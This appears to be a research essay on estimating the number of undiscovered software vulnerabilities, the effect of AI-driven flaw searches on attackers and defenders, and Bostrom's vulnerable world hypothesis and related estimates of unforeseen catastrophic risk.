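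Ozment and Schechter were replying to Eric Rescorla, who had questioned in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2004) whether finding flaws did any measurable good. Rescorla had found no convincing decline in the rate of flaw reports for three of the four operating systems he studied. Ozment and Schechter chose OpenBSD because its developers were unusually concerned with security, so their result may not apply to ordinary software.

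The decline could also mean that people were searching less, which can't be ruled out because vulnerability reports don't record the hours spent searching. More seriously, the estimate extrapolates from the flaws people were finding at the time. The OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found in 2026 dates from 1998, so it was in the code for nearly the whole study, and nothing in the pattern of reports could have revealed it. The 42 is better read as an estimate of how many more flaws people would have found if they had kept searching as they were.

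The decline seems to have been real and lasting. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, covers 263 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD up to 2020 and 1,630 in Firefox from 2011 to 2020. They concluded that both programs became less vulnerable over time, though recent developers did not necessarily write safer code than earlier ones.

### How often do two people find the same flaw?

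Rediscovery rates are another clue to the size of the stock, and two studies from 2017 give very different ones.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) is a RAND Corporation study of 207 exploits dating from 2002 to 2016. The exploits came from a private group of hackers, which RAND treated as a stand-in for a government's hacking team. In a typical year, other people discovered and published 5.7% of the flaws the group was keeping secret. The figure was 0.87% for a typical 90 days and 40% for the whole 14 years. The flaws stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years.

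Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, examined 2,679 vulnerabilities, nearly all of them serious, in four open-source programs. They counted how many had reports from at least two independent parties:

| Program | Vulnerabilities | Rediscovered | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
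| Total | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The results differ mainly because the studies compared different finders. RAND measured how often the public found flaws that one skilled, secretive group already had. Herr and colleagues measured how often any two parties reported the same flaw to its maker, and those parties often used similar tools. One party could be Google's own automated fuzzing system.

BUSBY's flaws may also have been harder to find, since the group wanted flaws that would work in attacks. Data from Bugcrowd, a company that runs programmes paying people to report flaws, partly supports this. The most severe flaws reported through Bugcrowd had duplicate reports 16.9% of the time, compared with 28.1% for the next most severe.

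Neither rate is very precise. Herr and colleagues could count rediscoveries only until a patch came out, because nobody gets credit for reporting a flaw after that. Their rates are therefore probably too low. OpenSSL's records don't even include the double discovery of Heartbleed. But some of the rediscoveries may not have been independent, because when a well-known researcher finds flaws in one part of a program, others tend to look there too.

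Capture-recapture assumes that if the public finds 5.7% of BUSBY's flaws in a year, it also finds about 5.7% of all flaws of that kind. The total would then be about 17 times the number the public finds each year. This estimate is too high if BUSBY's flaws were harder to find than most. Ablon similarly notes that the low rate could mean that flaws are numerous or only that they are hard to find.

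Both studies are from before AI could find many flaws. Rediscovery may be more common now. For example, Google's and Anthropic's models found the same flaw in EDK II within about four months of each other. The more common rediscovery is, the more likely it is that fixing a flaw deprives attackers of one they would also have found. But if rediscovery rises because everyone is using similar models, the number of undiscovered flaws will seem smaller than it is.

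### Each new flaw costs more than the last

Searchers can also look at how quickly the computing power needed to find new flaws is rising. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) ran two widely used fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer can find the same flaws in about half the time. But finding more flaws in the same time requires exponentially more machines, with each additional flaw multiplying the number needed.

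Each new flaw takes more testing to find than the last because some flaws are far rarer than others. Suppose one random input in a thousand triggers the first flaw, one in ten thousand triggers the second, and one in a hundred thousand triggers the third. Each flaw then takes about ten times as much testing as the one before. If the pattern continues, finding six flaws takes about a thousand times as much testing as finding three.

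A fuzzer may stop finding flaws while many remain in the program, because finding more would cost more than its owner can afford. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models the rate at which fuzzers and people discover flaws after t months as C/tᵅ, where C is the initial rate and α measures how quickly the search gets harder. α was between 2 and 4 for a simple type of fuzzer, depending on the program, and about 0.4 for the crowd of people taking part in a programme that paid for flaws.

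If α is 2, the discovery rate after ten months is 1% of the rate after one month. If α is 0.4, it is still 40%, and searching for ten times as long finds about four times as many flaws in total. The supply of flaws is finite, so the crowd can't keep up this pattern forever, but it might for many years. People probably keep finding flaws for longer because they differ from one another and newcomers bring new ideas. If so, several different AI models should keep finding flaws for longer than many copies of one model.

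*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) suggests treating software flaws like species to estimate whether a search will keep finding new ones. Suppose a biologist has caught 1,000 butterflies, and 20 of them are each the only one of their species in the collection. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is then about 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The biologist nearly missed those 20 species, so their number gives a good idea of how many others remain uncaught. If nearly every species had turned up several times, there would probably be few left to find.

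If a fuzzer has produced 1,000 crashes, and 20 of them come from flaws that have caused only one crash each, the next crash has about a 2% chance of revealing a new flaw. Ecologists estimate the minimum number of unseen species by squaring the number of species seen once and dividing by twice the number seen twice. By the same formula, if 20 flaws have caused one crash each and 10 have caused two, at least 20 more flaws probably remain undiscovered.

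This helps decide whether to continue a search, but it applies only to that search method. A fuzzer working on FFmpeg might have had almost no chance of finding anything new even though the flaw that needs 65,536 slices was still there.

AI searches also require experts to check the results, which costs more per flaw as flaws get rarer. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) calculates that Anthropic's first search of Firefox produced 5.1 reports for every one that Mozilla accepted as a vulnerability. If an expert costs $100 to $250 an hour and needs half an hour to two hours per report, checking adds $255 to $2,545 per accepted flaw. If later searches produced ten reports per accepted flaw, that cost would roughly double, even if the AI were free. So people may stop searching well before the flaws run out, unless models get better at checking their own reports.

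### Are the flaws finite?

Mozilla is the most optimistic. It wrote in April 2026 that software defects are finite and that "we are entering a world where we can finally find them all."

*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Jonathan Spring, 2023) argues that there are always more vulnerabilities to find in any modern software. The argument starts from Alan Turing's proof that no program can predict, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that used the first to predict its own behavior and then did the opposite.

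Rice's theorem, a related result, extends this to essentially any interesting question about what programs do, including whether they are secure. For example, a program might carry out a long calculation and publish your password if the calculation ever finishes. To know whether the program is safe, you would have to know whether the calculation finishes, and no method can determine that for every calculation.

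Turing's proof is about imaginary machines with unlimited memory, while real computers are finite. Spring argues that the proof is still relevant to them because a program connected to a network or a keyboard can receive unlimited input. Even a modest isolated computer has far too many possible states for anyone to check them all.

But the theorem rules out only a method that works for every program, so it doesn't imply that every program has endless flaws. People can prove that some programs have certain properties, and Spring agrees that this is easier if they write the program and the proof together. A single mistake can also allow endless harmful inputs. For example, infinitely many videos could trigger the FFmpeg flaw, but developers could fix it with one change.

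Spring is more convincing about why the work never quite ends in practice. Spring defines a vulnerability as anything that lets someone violate a system's security policy, and policies differ between organisations and change over time. For instance, some servers that look up internet addresses are supposed to answer anybody, but answering outsiders is a vulnerability if the server is meant only for people inside one company. Proofs also cover only what they state. Böhme mentions a hacker who stole $31 million in 2017 through a flaw in code for a protocol whose formal proof of security did not cover the code.

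Mozilla and Spring could therefore both be partly right. If a program and its security policy stay the same, the number of mistakes in the code is finite, but there is no general way to know when someone has found the last one. Spring advises spending more on distributing patches quickly and on building systems that can survive an attack, which is sensible even if the number is finite but large.

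Chauvin, who co-wrote Epoch AI's review of Mythos Preview, thinks AI has changed how thoroughly people search for flaws. Until recently, attackers and defenders each examined a small part of the world's software and seldom found the same flaws. Chauvin calls this kind of searching sparse sampling. AI makes it possible for defenders to examine nearly everything, which is called dense sampling.

Chauvin guesses that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and tools, found 70 to 80% of the severe flaws in the programs it reviewed. If so, no later model will find as many old flaws in them. Chauvin reasons that most severe flaws are fairly easy to spot once somebody reads the right code, and that nobody had ever searched most of these programs for flaws. Chauvin admits exceptions, such as flaws that depend on the exact timing of two events and weaknesses in cryptographic protocols.

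Aggarwal and Singh, two executives at HackerOne, a company that sells security testing, draw the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. In *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, they argue that flaws were always dense and that older tools were too weak to reveal this. In their hypothetical example, one AI search finds 800 flaws and an equal search afterwards finds 720, so the removal formula gives a starting total of 8,000. Finding more flaws with a stronger tool does suggest that there were more than people thought, but only further searches can show how many are left.

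### What happens when people search again

A good test would run the same model on the same program several times with equal effort, and have developers fix the flaws found after each run. Nobody seems to have published such a test on a large program. The closest is a series of AI searches of Firefox, but each search used a stronger model than the last. The number of flaws found rose from 22 with Opus 4.6 to 271 with Mythos Preview, so the removal formula, which estimates the total from how quickly the finds decline, gives a negative number.

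GPT-6 Cyber's later search allows a rough check of Chauvin's guess. If earlier searches had found 70 to 80% of the severe flaws in Firefox, the number remaining would be 25 to 43% of the number found. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 high-severity flaws, which is 28% of the 293 from the first two searches. This is consistent with the guess if all 293 were severe and GPT-6 Cyber found at least about 65% of the remaining severe flaws. If fewer than about 190 of the 293 were severe, the guess was too optimistic, unless many of the 81 were in new code.

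Results for curl are more encouraging, since Mythos Preview found just one minor vulnerability after other AI tools had searched it. But curl is much smaller than Firefox and unusually well maintained, so it may be an exception. Vulnerabilities are probably sparse in some software and dense in others, and the average may not describe either well.

Searches that use many models at once could provide better estimates. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) compared 24 combinations of models and settings on one codebase, and they found 265 separate security problems. Böhme's method suits this kind of test because the number of flaws that only one model finds helps estimate how many all of them miss. The count should be treated with some caution, because the models rated 91 of the problems as high or critical and the software's maintainers usually thought such ratings were too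 high.

Public records don't yet show how many flaws remain. *SoK* reports that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026 and that a growing share had high or critical ratings. We would expect a surge like this whether AI was using up a moderate supply of undiscovered flaws or had only begun to find an enormous number. In the first case, reports of flaws in old code should start to fall within a few years, even as models improve.

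### New code refills the stock

In *Curves of Error*, Geer (2019) roughly estimated that programmers create 4 billion new flaws a year, assuming they write 100 billion lines of code a year with 40 flaws in every thousand lines.

Most software bugs have no effect on security. In OpenBSD, Ozment and Schechter counted an average of 0.0066 reported vulnerabilities per thousand lines of code. At that rate, 100 billion lines would contain about 660,000 vulnerabilities, almost 14 times the roughly 48,000 published in 2025, according to Chauvin. The real figure could be higher, since few programmers are as careful as OpenBSD's and the OpenBSD count left out flaws that nobody had found. But a lot of new code is in small private programs that attackers may never see.

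The amount of new code in an update is a poor guide to how many flaws it contains. OpenBSD 2.4 added or changed about 420,000 lines, and people later found 14 vulnerabilities in them. Version 2.9 added or changed more than 2.2 million, partly by renaming files, and people found 4. Ozment and Schechter found no statistically significant link between the size of an update and its number of flaws, though they had only eight updates to compare. Version 2.4 contained new security features, which may have attracted more people looking for flaws.

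In the long run, the number of undiscovered flaws depends on how many new ones programmers introduce each year and what share of the existing ones people find and remove. Suppose a program gains 100 flaws a year and people find and remove 20% of its flaws each year. The total will settle at 500, where removals also equal 100 a year. If AI raises the removal rate to 60%, the total will settle at about 167. But if AI also helps programmers write three times as much code of the same quality, the program will gain 300 flaws a year and the total will stay at 500.

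AI could also reduce the number of new flaws. Chauvin expects developers to search new code with AI before they release it, so that it ships with few flaws. Users also don't have to install patches for flaws that are fixed before release.

Mozilla's confidence depends on people being able to understand Firefox's code, and the company warns that software may become too complex for people to follow as AI writes more of it. The difficulty of finding flaws could then grow as fast as AI's ability to find them.

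## How much catastrophic risk could come from dangers nobody has identified?

Researchers can estimate how many flaws remain in a program from the flaws people have already found, but nobody can estimate the risk of a civilization-ruining discovery this way, because our civilization has never made one. Philosophers have tried to judge the danger from humanity's record so far, but that record can support a figure of 0.5% or 50%, depending on the assumptions. The best-known estimate for this century, 1 in 30, is one person's judgement.

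### The urn and the black ball

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. Each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. White balls are beneficial, and gray ones are moderately harmful or have mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. We can't put a ball back, because we can't un-invent things. Bostrom thinks we have avoided a black ball so far by luck.

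Informally, the vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. The exact version is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that are "extremely likely" to devastate civilization, unless the world has moved far enough away from what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition is roughly how the world is now:

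- States can't watch people closely enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal, even if almost everyone strongly objects to it.
- No institution can reliably make countries cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have many different motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

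"Devastation" means anything at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's population, or cutting world economic output by more than half for over a decade. That death toll would be more than twice that of both world wars and the Spanish flu combined, as a share of population. But the hypothesis could be true even if no invention could kill everyone. Bostrom leaves open whether it is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

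### What if nuclear bombs were easy to make?

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Nuclear bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have caused a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

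Szilard would have wanted to keep the method secret, but he could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without hinting at the reason. If a government had banned nuclear physics, the physicists who lost their jobs would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Scientists abroad would have found the method independently. After the first cities exploded, governments could have confiscated glass and batteries, but people would have hidden some. Bostrom's optimistic version ends with abandoned cities, constant police raids and summary executions. In his pessimistic version, society collapses until nobody can build a bomb, and the danger returns once people relearn how to make glass and generate electricity.

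The danger in this story comes from a fact of physics that would have been true long before Szilard's walk. So although Bostrom writes about inventions, a black ball can also be a latent vulnerability. An AI might reveal such a vulnerability just by answering a scientific question.

Very few people would need to misuse the method. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would do so whatever the punishment, which means over 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. Even halving that group might not help much, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization. Suppose 10,000 people are willing, and the number needed is between one and 10,000, with each factor of ten equally likely. Cutting the group to 5,000 prevents devastation only if more than 5,000 are needed, which has a probability of about 7.5%. Bostrom's own rough estimate of the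 benefit is 5% or 10%.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

Easy nuclear bombs are the first of the four kinds of vulnerability that Bostrom describes:

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Easy nuclear bombs |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong reasons to use their most destructive weapons | A nuclear arms race in which whoever strikes first escapes retaliation |
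| 2b | Huge numbers of people each gain by doing slight damage, which adds up to devastation | A climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than ours |
| 0 | Well-meaning people cause devastation by accident because a technology has a hidden risk | A physics experiment that converts the Earth into "strange matter" |

A real miscalculation shows how such an accident could happen. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb test to release the energy of 6 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, scientists had calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and correctly concluded that it would not. Bostrom suggests we were lucky that the mistake was in the lithium calculation rather than the atmospheric one.

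More capable AI could reduce the risk of accidents by finding such mistakes before anyone runs the test. But the same ability might help somebody discover an easy way to cause mass destruction.

### What Bostrom says about surveillance

Bostrom argues that to be generally able to survive black balls, civilization would need two things it now lacks: policing that stops almost every individual plot, and global governance that can restrain states. To illustrate the first, he describes a world in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. The tag's cameras and microphones record constantly and send the recording to AI systems, which alert human officers to suspicious behavior. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world economic output.

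Bostrom gives no overall verdict on mass surveillance or world government. He claims only that the vulnerable world hypothesis is one more reason to favor them, and that this reason is stronger the more likely the hypothesis is to be true. The hypothesis supports only the power to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns. Surveillance of citizens would also do little about states that have strong reasons to strike first.

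However, Bostrom questions whether we can safely wait until a danger appears. A surveillance system would take many years to build, but within days of a new scientific result being published, someone might explain online how to misuse it. He considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, but admits this could make oppression more likely.

### Can a safe past tell us the odds?

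The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule that we can use to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. Applied to the urn, it treats every possible share of black balls, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely before the first draw. After n harmless draws, the chance that the next one is harmless is (n + 1)/(n + 2). To find the chance that the next m draws are all harmless, we multiply the chances for each draw:

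(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

The chance of at least one black ball is the remainder, m/(n + m + 1). After 99 harmless draws, the chance of at least one black ball in the next 100 is 100/200, or 50%.

This is not a reliable forecast, partly because the rule's starting assumption implies that before inventing anything, people should have expected half of all inventions to be fatal. If we start instead with a 50% chance that the urn has no black balls, and spread the other 50% evenly over all possible shares of black balls, then after 99 harmless draws we should be 99% sure that there are none. The chance of drawing one in the next 100 is then about 0.5%, a hundredth of what the rule gives for the same record.

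The result also depends on what counts as a draw. Including minor inventions makes little difference because it raises the past and future totals by about the same factor: 9,900 harmless draws followed by 10,000 more still give about a 50% chance of disaster. But if we count years instead of inventions, we have had roughly 10,000 harmless draws since people began farming, and the chance of disaster in the next century is about 1%. If we count inventions and AI makes ten times as many discoveries in the next century as people have made so far, 99 past draws and 990 future ones give a 91% chance.

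It isn't clear which past draws were harmless. Bostrom considers nuclear weapons a gray ball, but President Kennedy thought the chance of the Cuban missile crisis leading to nuclear war had been between one in three and one in two. Some scholars, however, think the chance of nuclear war has always been very low.

The most serious problem is that Laplace's rule assumes future discoveries will be like past ones. Past discoveries were all within reach of human effort, so their safety may be weak evidence about discoveries that take far more reasoning or computing. On a small scale, OpenBSD's users had 27 years without a reported attack, which gave them no warning of the flaw that an AI search then found. But AI-led discoveries might be safer than past ones if people also use AI to work out the consequences before they publish.

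We can't learn much from the absence of alien visitors either. It could mean that all technical civilizations soon destroy themselves, but we would also see no visitors if such civilizations were rare. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought it premature to despair over the first explanation, in a 1978 passage that opens Nielsen's (2023) discussion of Bostrom's hypothesis.

### Do survivors underestimate the danger?

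A civilization's historical record can't include a catastrophe that wiped it out, so the record can understate the risk of one. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom examine this problem for natural disasters, such as asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions, in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). Suppose that in some period, a giant eruption has a 50% chance of happening and people have a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 100 planets with these odds, 50 would have no eruption, 5 would have one that people survive, and 45 would have one that kills everyone. Only 5 of the 55 planets that still have people, or about 9%, would have an eruption in their past, although the true chance of an eruption was 50%, or 5.5 times as high.

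If eruptions always killed everyone, nobody would ever find one in their past, however common eruptions were. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history gives us no basis for confidence about events that would certainly wipe us out.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this neglects the evidence from our survival. The example starts from a known chance of an eruption, but in reality we know the record and have to infer the chance. Suppose our record covers 11 periods and contains one eruption, which people survived. If eruptions have a 50% chance in each period, the probability of that record is 11 × 0.5¹¹ × 0.1, or about 0.05%. If they have a 1-in-11 chance, it is about 3.9%, or 72 times as high. The record therefore strongly favors the lower rate, which is the rate we observed. The 10% chance of surviving an eruption appears in both calculations, so it doesn't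 affect the comparison.

Thomas also imagines a Martian who watches the Earth but is in no danger from its volcanoes. The Martian could reasonably infer from Earth's history that giant eruptions are rare, and people on Earth know the same facts. A dangerous world probably has fewer people in it over time, and the most disputed step in the argument is whether that should affect what each person believes. Thomas thinks ordinary reasoning about chances shouldn't depend on it.

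Thomas's reply seems right for the volcano example, because it uses the whole record rather than part of it. An earlier post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, also rejects the effect, though its author was "extremely uncertain". *A Pin and a Balloon* accepts it and adds that a natural catastrophe may be long overdue, so that a surprisingly small human action could set it off, as a pin bursts an overfilled balloon. The paper suggests runaway global warming as an example, and being that close to it would be a latent vulnerability in the planet itself.

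The disagreement has limited practical importance because both views imply that natural physics disasters are very rare. Physicists once argued that particle accelerators were safe because cosmic rays had caused more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth. Ćirković and colleagues object that nobody would be here if the Earth had been destroyed. But they accept another calculation, based on the ages of planets, which suggests that the worst kind of natural physics disaster happens in our galaxy less than once in a billion years.

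If Thomas is right, our long survival also suggests a limit on how large the danger from unidentified natural threats could be. The philosopher Toby Ord makes this argument in the podcast episode *#72* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural threats had a 1% chance of wiping us out each century, our chance of lasting this long would have been about 2 in a billion. Ord concludes that the risk is less than about 1 in 2,000 per century.

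We can't do the same for dangers that people create, because industrial technology is less than three centuries old. If the risk were 1 in 30 per century, we would still have a 90% chance of surviving three centuries. Our survival so far therefore barely helps us tell a risk of 1 in 30 from one of 1 in 30 million.

### Ord's estimate of 1 in 30

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated a 1 in 30 chance that unforeseen human-made dangers would cause an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, through extinction, a collapse from which we never recover, or a permanent dystopia. He put the risk from unaligned AI at 1 in 10, from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and from nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each.

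The 1 in 30 is Ord's personal judgement, like the book's other estimates, and his general reasons are easier to follow than the exact number. He said in the podcast that people discovered many of the known natural threats only in the last hundred years, and that he saw no particular signs that we were running out of threats to discover. Experts have also been slow to see dangers that people were about to create. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility", and four years later he was overseeing the first nuclear reactor.

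Ord says each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, which gives a range from 1 in 90 to 1 in 10. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, forum writer MichaelA thought even this range might be too narrow, since such an estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. MichaelA was also surprised that Ord considered unforeseen dangers about 33 times as risky as nuclear war, but had no better figure. Ord's later review of how the risks have changed, *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), concentrates on climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI rather than unforeseen dangers.

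One reason to think 1 in 30 is too high is that we might expect smaller disasters first. If new technologies often came close to killing everyone, some should already have killed a tenth of the population, and none has. This argument is good for dangers that can cause harm at any scale, such as weapons, but weaker for dangers with a threshold, such as the sudden collapse of coupled networks.

Nobody can test a number like Ord's, because this century will happen only once. The number expresses how confident Ord is, and other people can use it to decide what deserves attention. Someone who thinks it is roughly right should probably spend more on watching for new dangers than someone who thinks the chance is 1 in 30,000.

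The figure could also fall without the world becoming any safer. In 2020, few people had thought seriously about the risks of mirror life. Scientists have since identified it as a candidate for a black ball, so any risk it poses no longer counts as unforeseen.

### Is the urn a misleading picture?

The simple version of Bostrom's urn leaves out how one technology often protects us from another. For example, vaccines protect people from diseases, and patches protect computers from exploits. Bostrom accepts that a period of vulnerability can end when people develop an affordable defence, but he worries that some dangers may never have one.

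The order of discovery matters too, because a defense helps most if it arrives before the danger. Bostrom recommends speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, a policy he calls differential technological development. He admits that this makes no sense if the color of every ball is a complete surprise. He therefore suggests imagining that the balls have textures that hint at their colors, and that strings connect some of them, so that drawing one pulls out others.

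Disaster is inevitable only if the risk stays high, though the urn can also make it look inevitable regardless, since anyone who keeps drawing from an urn with a black ball in it will eventually draw it. At a constant risk of 1 in 30 per century, the chance of catastrophe within 100 centuries is about 97%. If the risk starts at 1 in 30 but halves every century, the chance that catastrophe ever happens is only about 6.5%. Bostrom says his hypothesis does not mean civilization is doomed, because people could change the semi-anarchic condition.

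The hypothesis is also very hard to refute. Even a thousand safe years would not disprove it, because its claim is that dangerous capabilities will arrive "at some point".

Bostrom's remedies could also cause a catastrophe. He acknowledges that mass surveillance could protect dictators from rebellion, and that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, there might be no rival left to show that a better system was possible. The result could be a permanent dystopia, which Ord counts as an existential catastrophe. Intrusive policing might also radicalise some people and so enlarge the group it was meant to stop. The software used to watch everyone would have undiscovered flaws of its own. Stopping all research would avoid these dangers, but Bostrom thinks it would mean giving up so much that it would count as an existential catastrophe too.

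### The fragile world hypothesis

Civilization might also collapse without anyone drawing a black ball. Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* argues that useful technologies can make society fragile as they accumulate, because each one depends on others. It replaces the urn with a robot exploring a dangerous landscape. The robot might fall into a trap, which is like drawing a black ball, or its digging might weaken the ground until the ground collapses.

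Suppose a system stops working if any one of its parts fails, and each part independently has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. The system has about a 10% chance of failing that year if it has 10 parts, and about a 63% chance if it has 100.

Manheim gives farming as an example. A farm once needed little more than a family, some animals and a blacksmith, and could often borrow from its neighbours if something went wrong. A modern farm may need satellites, computer chips and distant servers, and their failure would affect many farms at once. Some shared dependencies go unnoticed until they fail. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, car makers discovered that their metallic paint suppliers all got pigment from the same factory, which had shut down.

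Companies have reason to protect themselves against such failures but not enough to protect everyone else, because a company can lose at most its own existence, while its collapse may also harm thousands of others. Manheim argues that moderate precautions could make matters worse by preventing small failures that would have revealed the problem. People might then build ever more complicated systems and throw away the older equipment they would need if those systems failed.

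Manheim hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, a shock big enough to cause complete collapse will become almost certain. He presents this as an addition to Bostrom's hypothesis, but it leads to different remedies. Watching for terrorists would not help, because the collapse could happen without anyone intending harm. Manheim recommends investing in technologies that make society more resilient and finding weak points before they fail.

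The evidence for growing fragility is stronger than the evidence that it must end in collapse. The CrowdStrike outage and the Iberian blackout both came from hidden dependencies, but society recovered from both. Manheim also points out that engineers have made computer networks robust by designing them to survive the failure of individual parts, though he thinks such designs protect mainly against failures the engineers expected.

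He lists several assumptions that could prove false. One is that people will keep choosing efficiency over resilience in at least one essential system, such as agriculture or communications. Another is that fragility will remain hard to detect. AI could make it easier to detect by tracing shared suppliers and simulating combinations of failures that nobody has had time to study. Companies would still have to share the necessary data and pay for repairs that mostly benefit other people.

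## Who will reach a hidden flaw first, attackers or defenders?

Finding a flaw early helps only if somebody repairs it before an attacker uses it. Attackers have the advantage when both sides can search only a small part of a system. Very thorough searching favours defenders, provided they fix most of what they find. In 2026 AI made searching far more thorough, but repairs fell behind. In October, two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, became a public test of whether defenders could make repairs before attackers struck.

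### One attacker and a million flaws

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson imagines a large program with a million flaws, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. With so many flaws, a tester finds one about every thousand hours. Paddy wants to break into the British Army's computers for the Irish Republican Army, but his day job leaves him only 1,000 hours a year for testing. Brian, who defends the computers, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and enough outside help to test for 10 million hours a year.

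After a year, Paddy has found one flaw and Brian, who has done 10,000 times as much work, has found about 10,000. That is 1% of the total, so there is only a 1% chance that Paddy's flaw is among them, and Brian will probably lose. The paper gives 100,000 flaws and 10% instead, but those figures don't follow from its own inputs.

Brian's chance of having found any particular flaw after t hours is 1 − e^(−t/1,000,000,000), which is 63% after a billion hours and above 99.9% after ten billion. In 2001 this was of little practical help to defenders, since a billion hours is a year's work for half a million people. It matters more now because a company can run thousands of copies of an AI model at once.

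Anderson saw other ways to help the defender. A single fix may remove many similar flaws, as when a new compiler (the program that turns source code into something a computer can run) prevents a common type of mistake. Designers can also keep the security-critical part of a system small enough to check completely, though he thought commercial pressure made this unlikely. If only 1% of the flaws affect security, Paddy, the attacker, needs 100 volunteers, but that is still far less effort than Brian, the defender, needs.

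### When both sides search harder

AI gives Paddy more testing time as well as Brian. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, work out what happens when both sides increase their efforts together. Suppose a program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, each at random. The number that the attacker has and the defender lacks is, on average:

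A × (N − D)/N

If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker has 9 that the defender doesn't know about. If each side finds 50, the attacker has 25. But if each finds 90, the attacker is back to 9, and if both find all 100, the attacker has none. At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more to use. Once each side has found half, more searching leaves the attacker with less, because the defender finds flaws the attacker was relying on faster than the attacker finds new ones.

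Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to building a wall along a border. A wall along the whole border is worth much more than twice as much as a wall along half of it, because an invader can go round the shorter wall, as Germany went round France's Maginot Line in 1940.

Anderson's example changes in the same way if Paddy and Brian both get more hours and Brian keeps his 10,000-fold lead:

| Brian's hours | Paddy's hours | Flaws Paddy finds | Chance that Brian has found any one of them | Flaws only Paddy has |
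|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1,000 | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 10 | 10% | 9 |
| 1 billion | 100,000 | 100 | 63% | 37 |
| 10 billion | 1 million | 1,000 | 99.995% | 0.05 |

If a tool made both of them a hundred times as productive, Paddy would have 37 usable flaws instead of one, but if it made them a thousand times as productive, he would have almost none. So AI could make security much worse for a while even if it eventually makes it much better.

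### Do the assumptions hold?

For simplicity, Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two sides' discoveries are independent, that nobody adds new flaws during the search, and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort until no flaws are left. They found that the overall pattern still holds if discoveries overlap or get harder over time.

Defenders benefit when they find the same flaws as attackers, and Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested that automated tools might overlap more than people do in the flaws they find. A hacking competition, Pwn2Own Berlin, provides some evidence of this. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 found a flaw in Firefox that Mozilla fixed two days before the contest, and that five of the six registered Firefox entries then withdrew. If most of those teams were relying on the same flaw, one fix stopped nearly all of them, whereas in Anderson's example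 a single fix would almost never stop anyone.

New code makes defence harder because it brings new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defence is clearly favoured in the long run only if defenders can find large majorities of their flaws faster than programmers add new ones. OpenAI's experience with Chrome is mildly encouraging. Its researchers reported five exploitable flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine, and Google fixed three of them within days of the flaws being introduced.

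The shape of the curve also depends on how much flaws differ in difficulty. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, Anderson assumes that some flaws are far harder to find than others, so the rate at which a tester finds new ones is roughly inversely proportional to the testing already done. With this assumption, and under ideal conditions, making every flaw easier to find helps attackers and defenders equally, and there is no point at which the defender wins outright.

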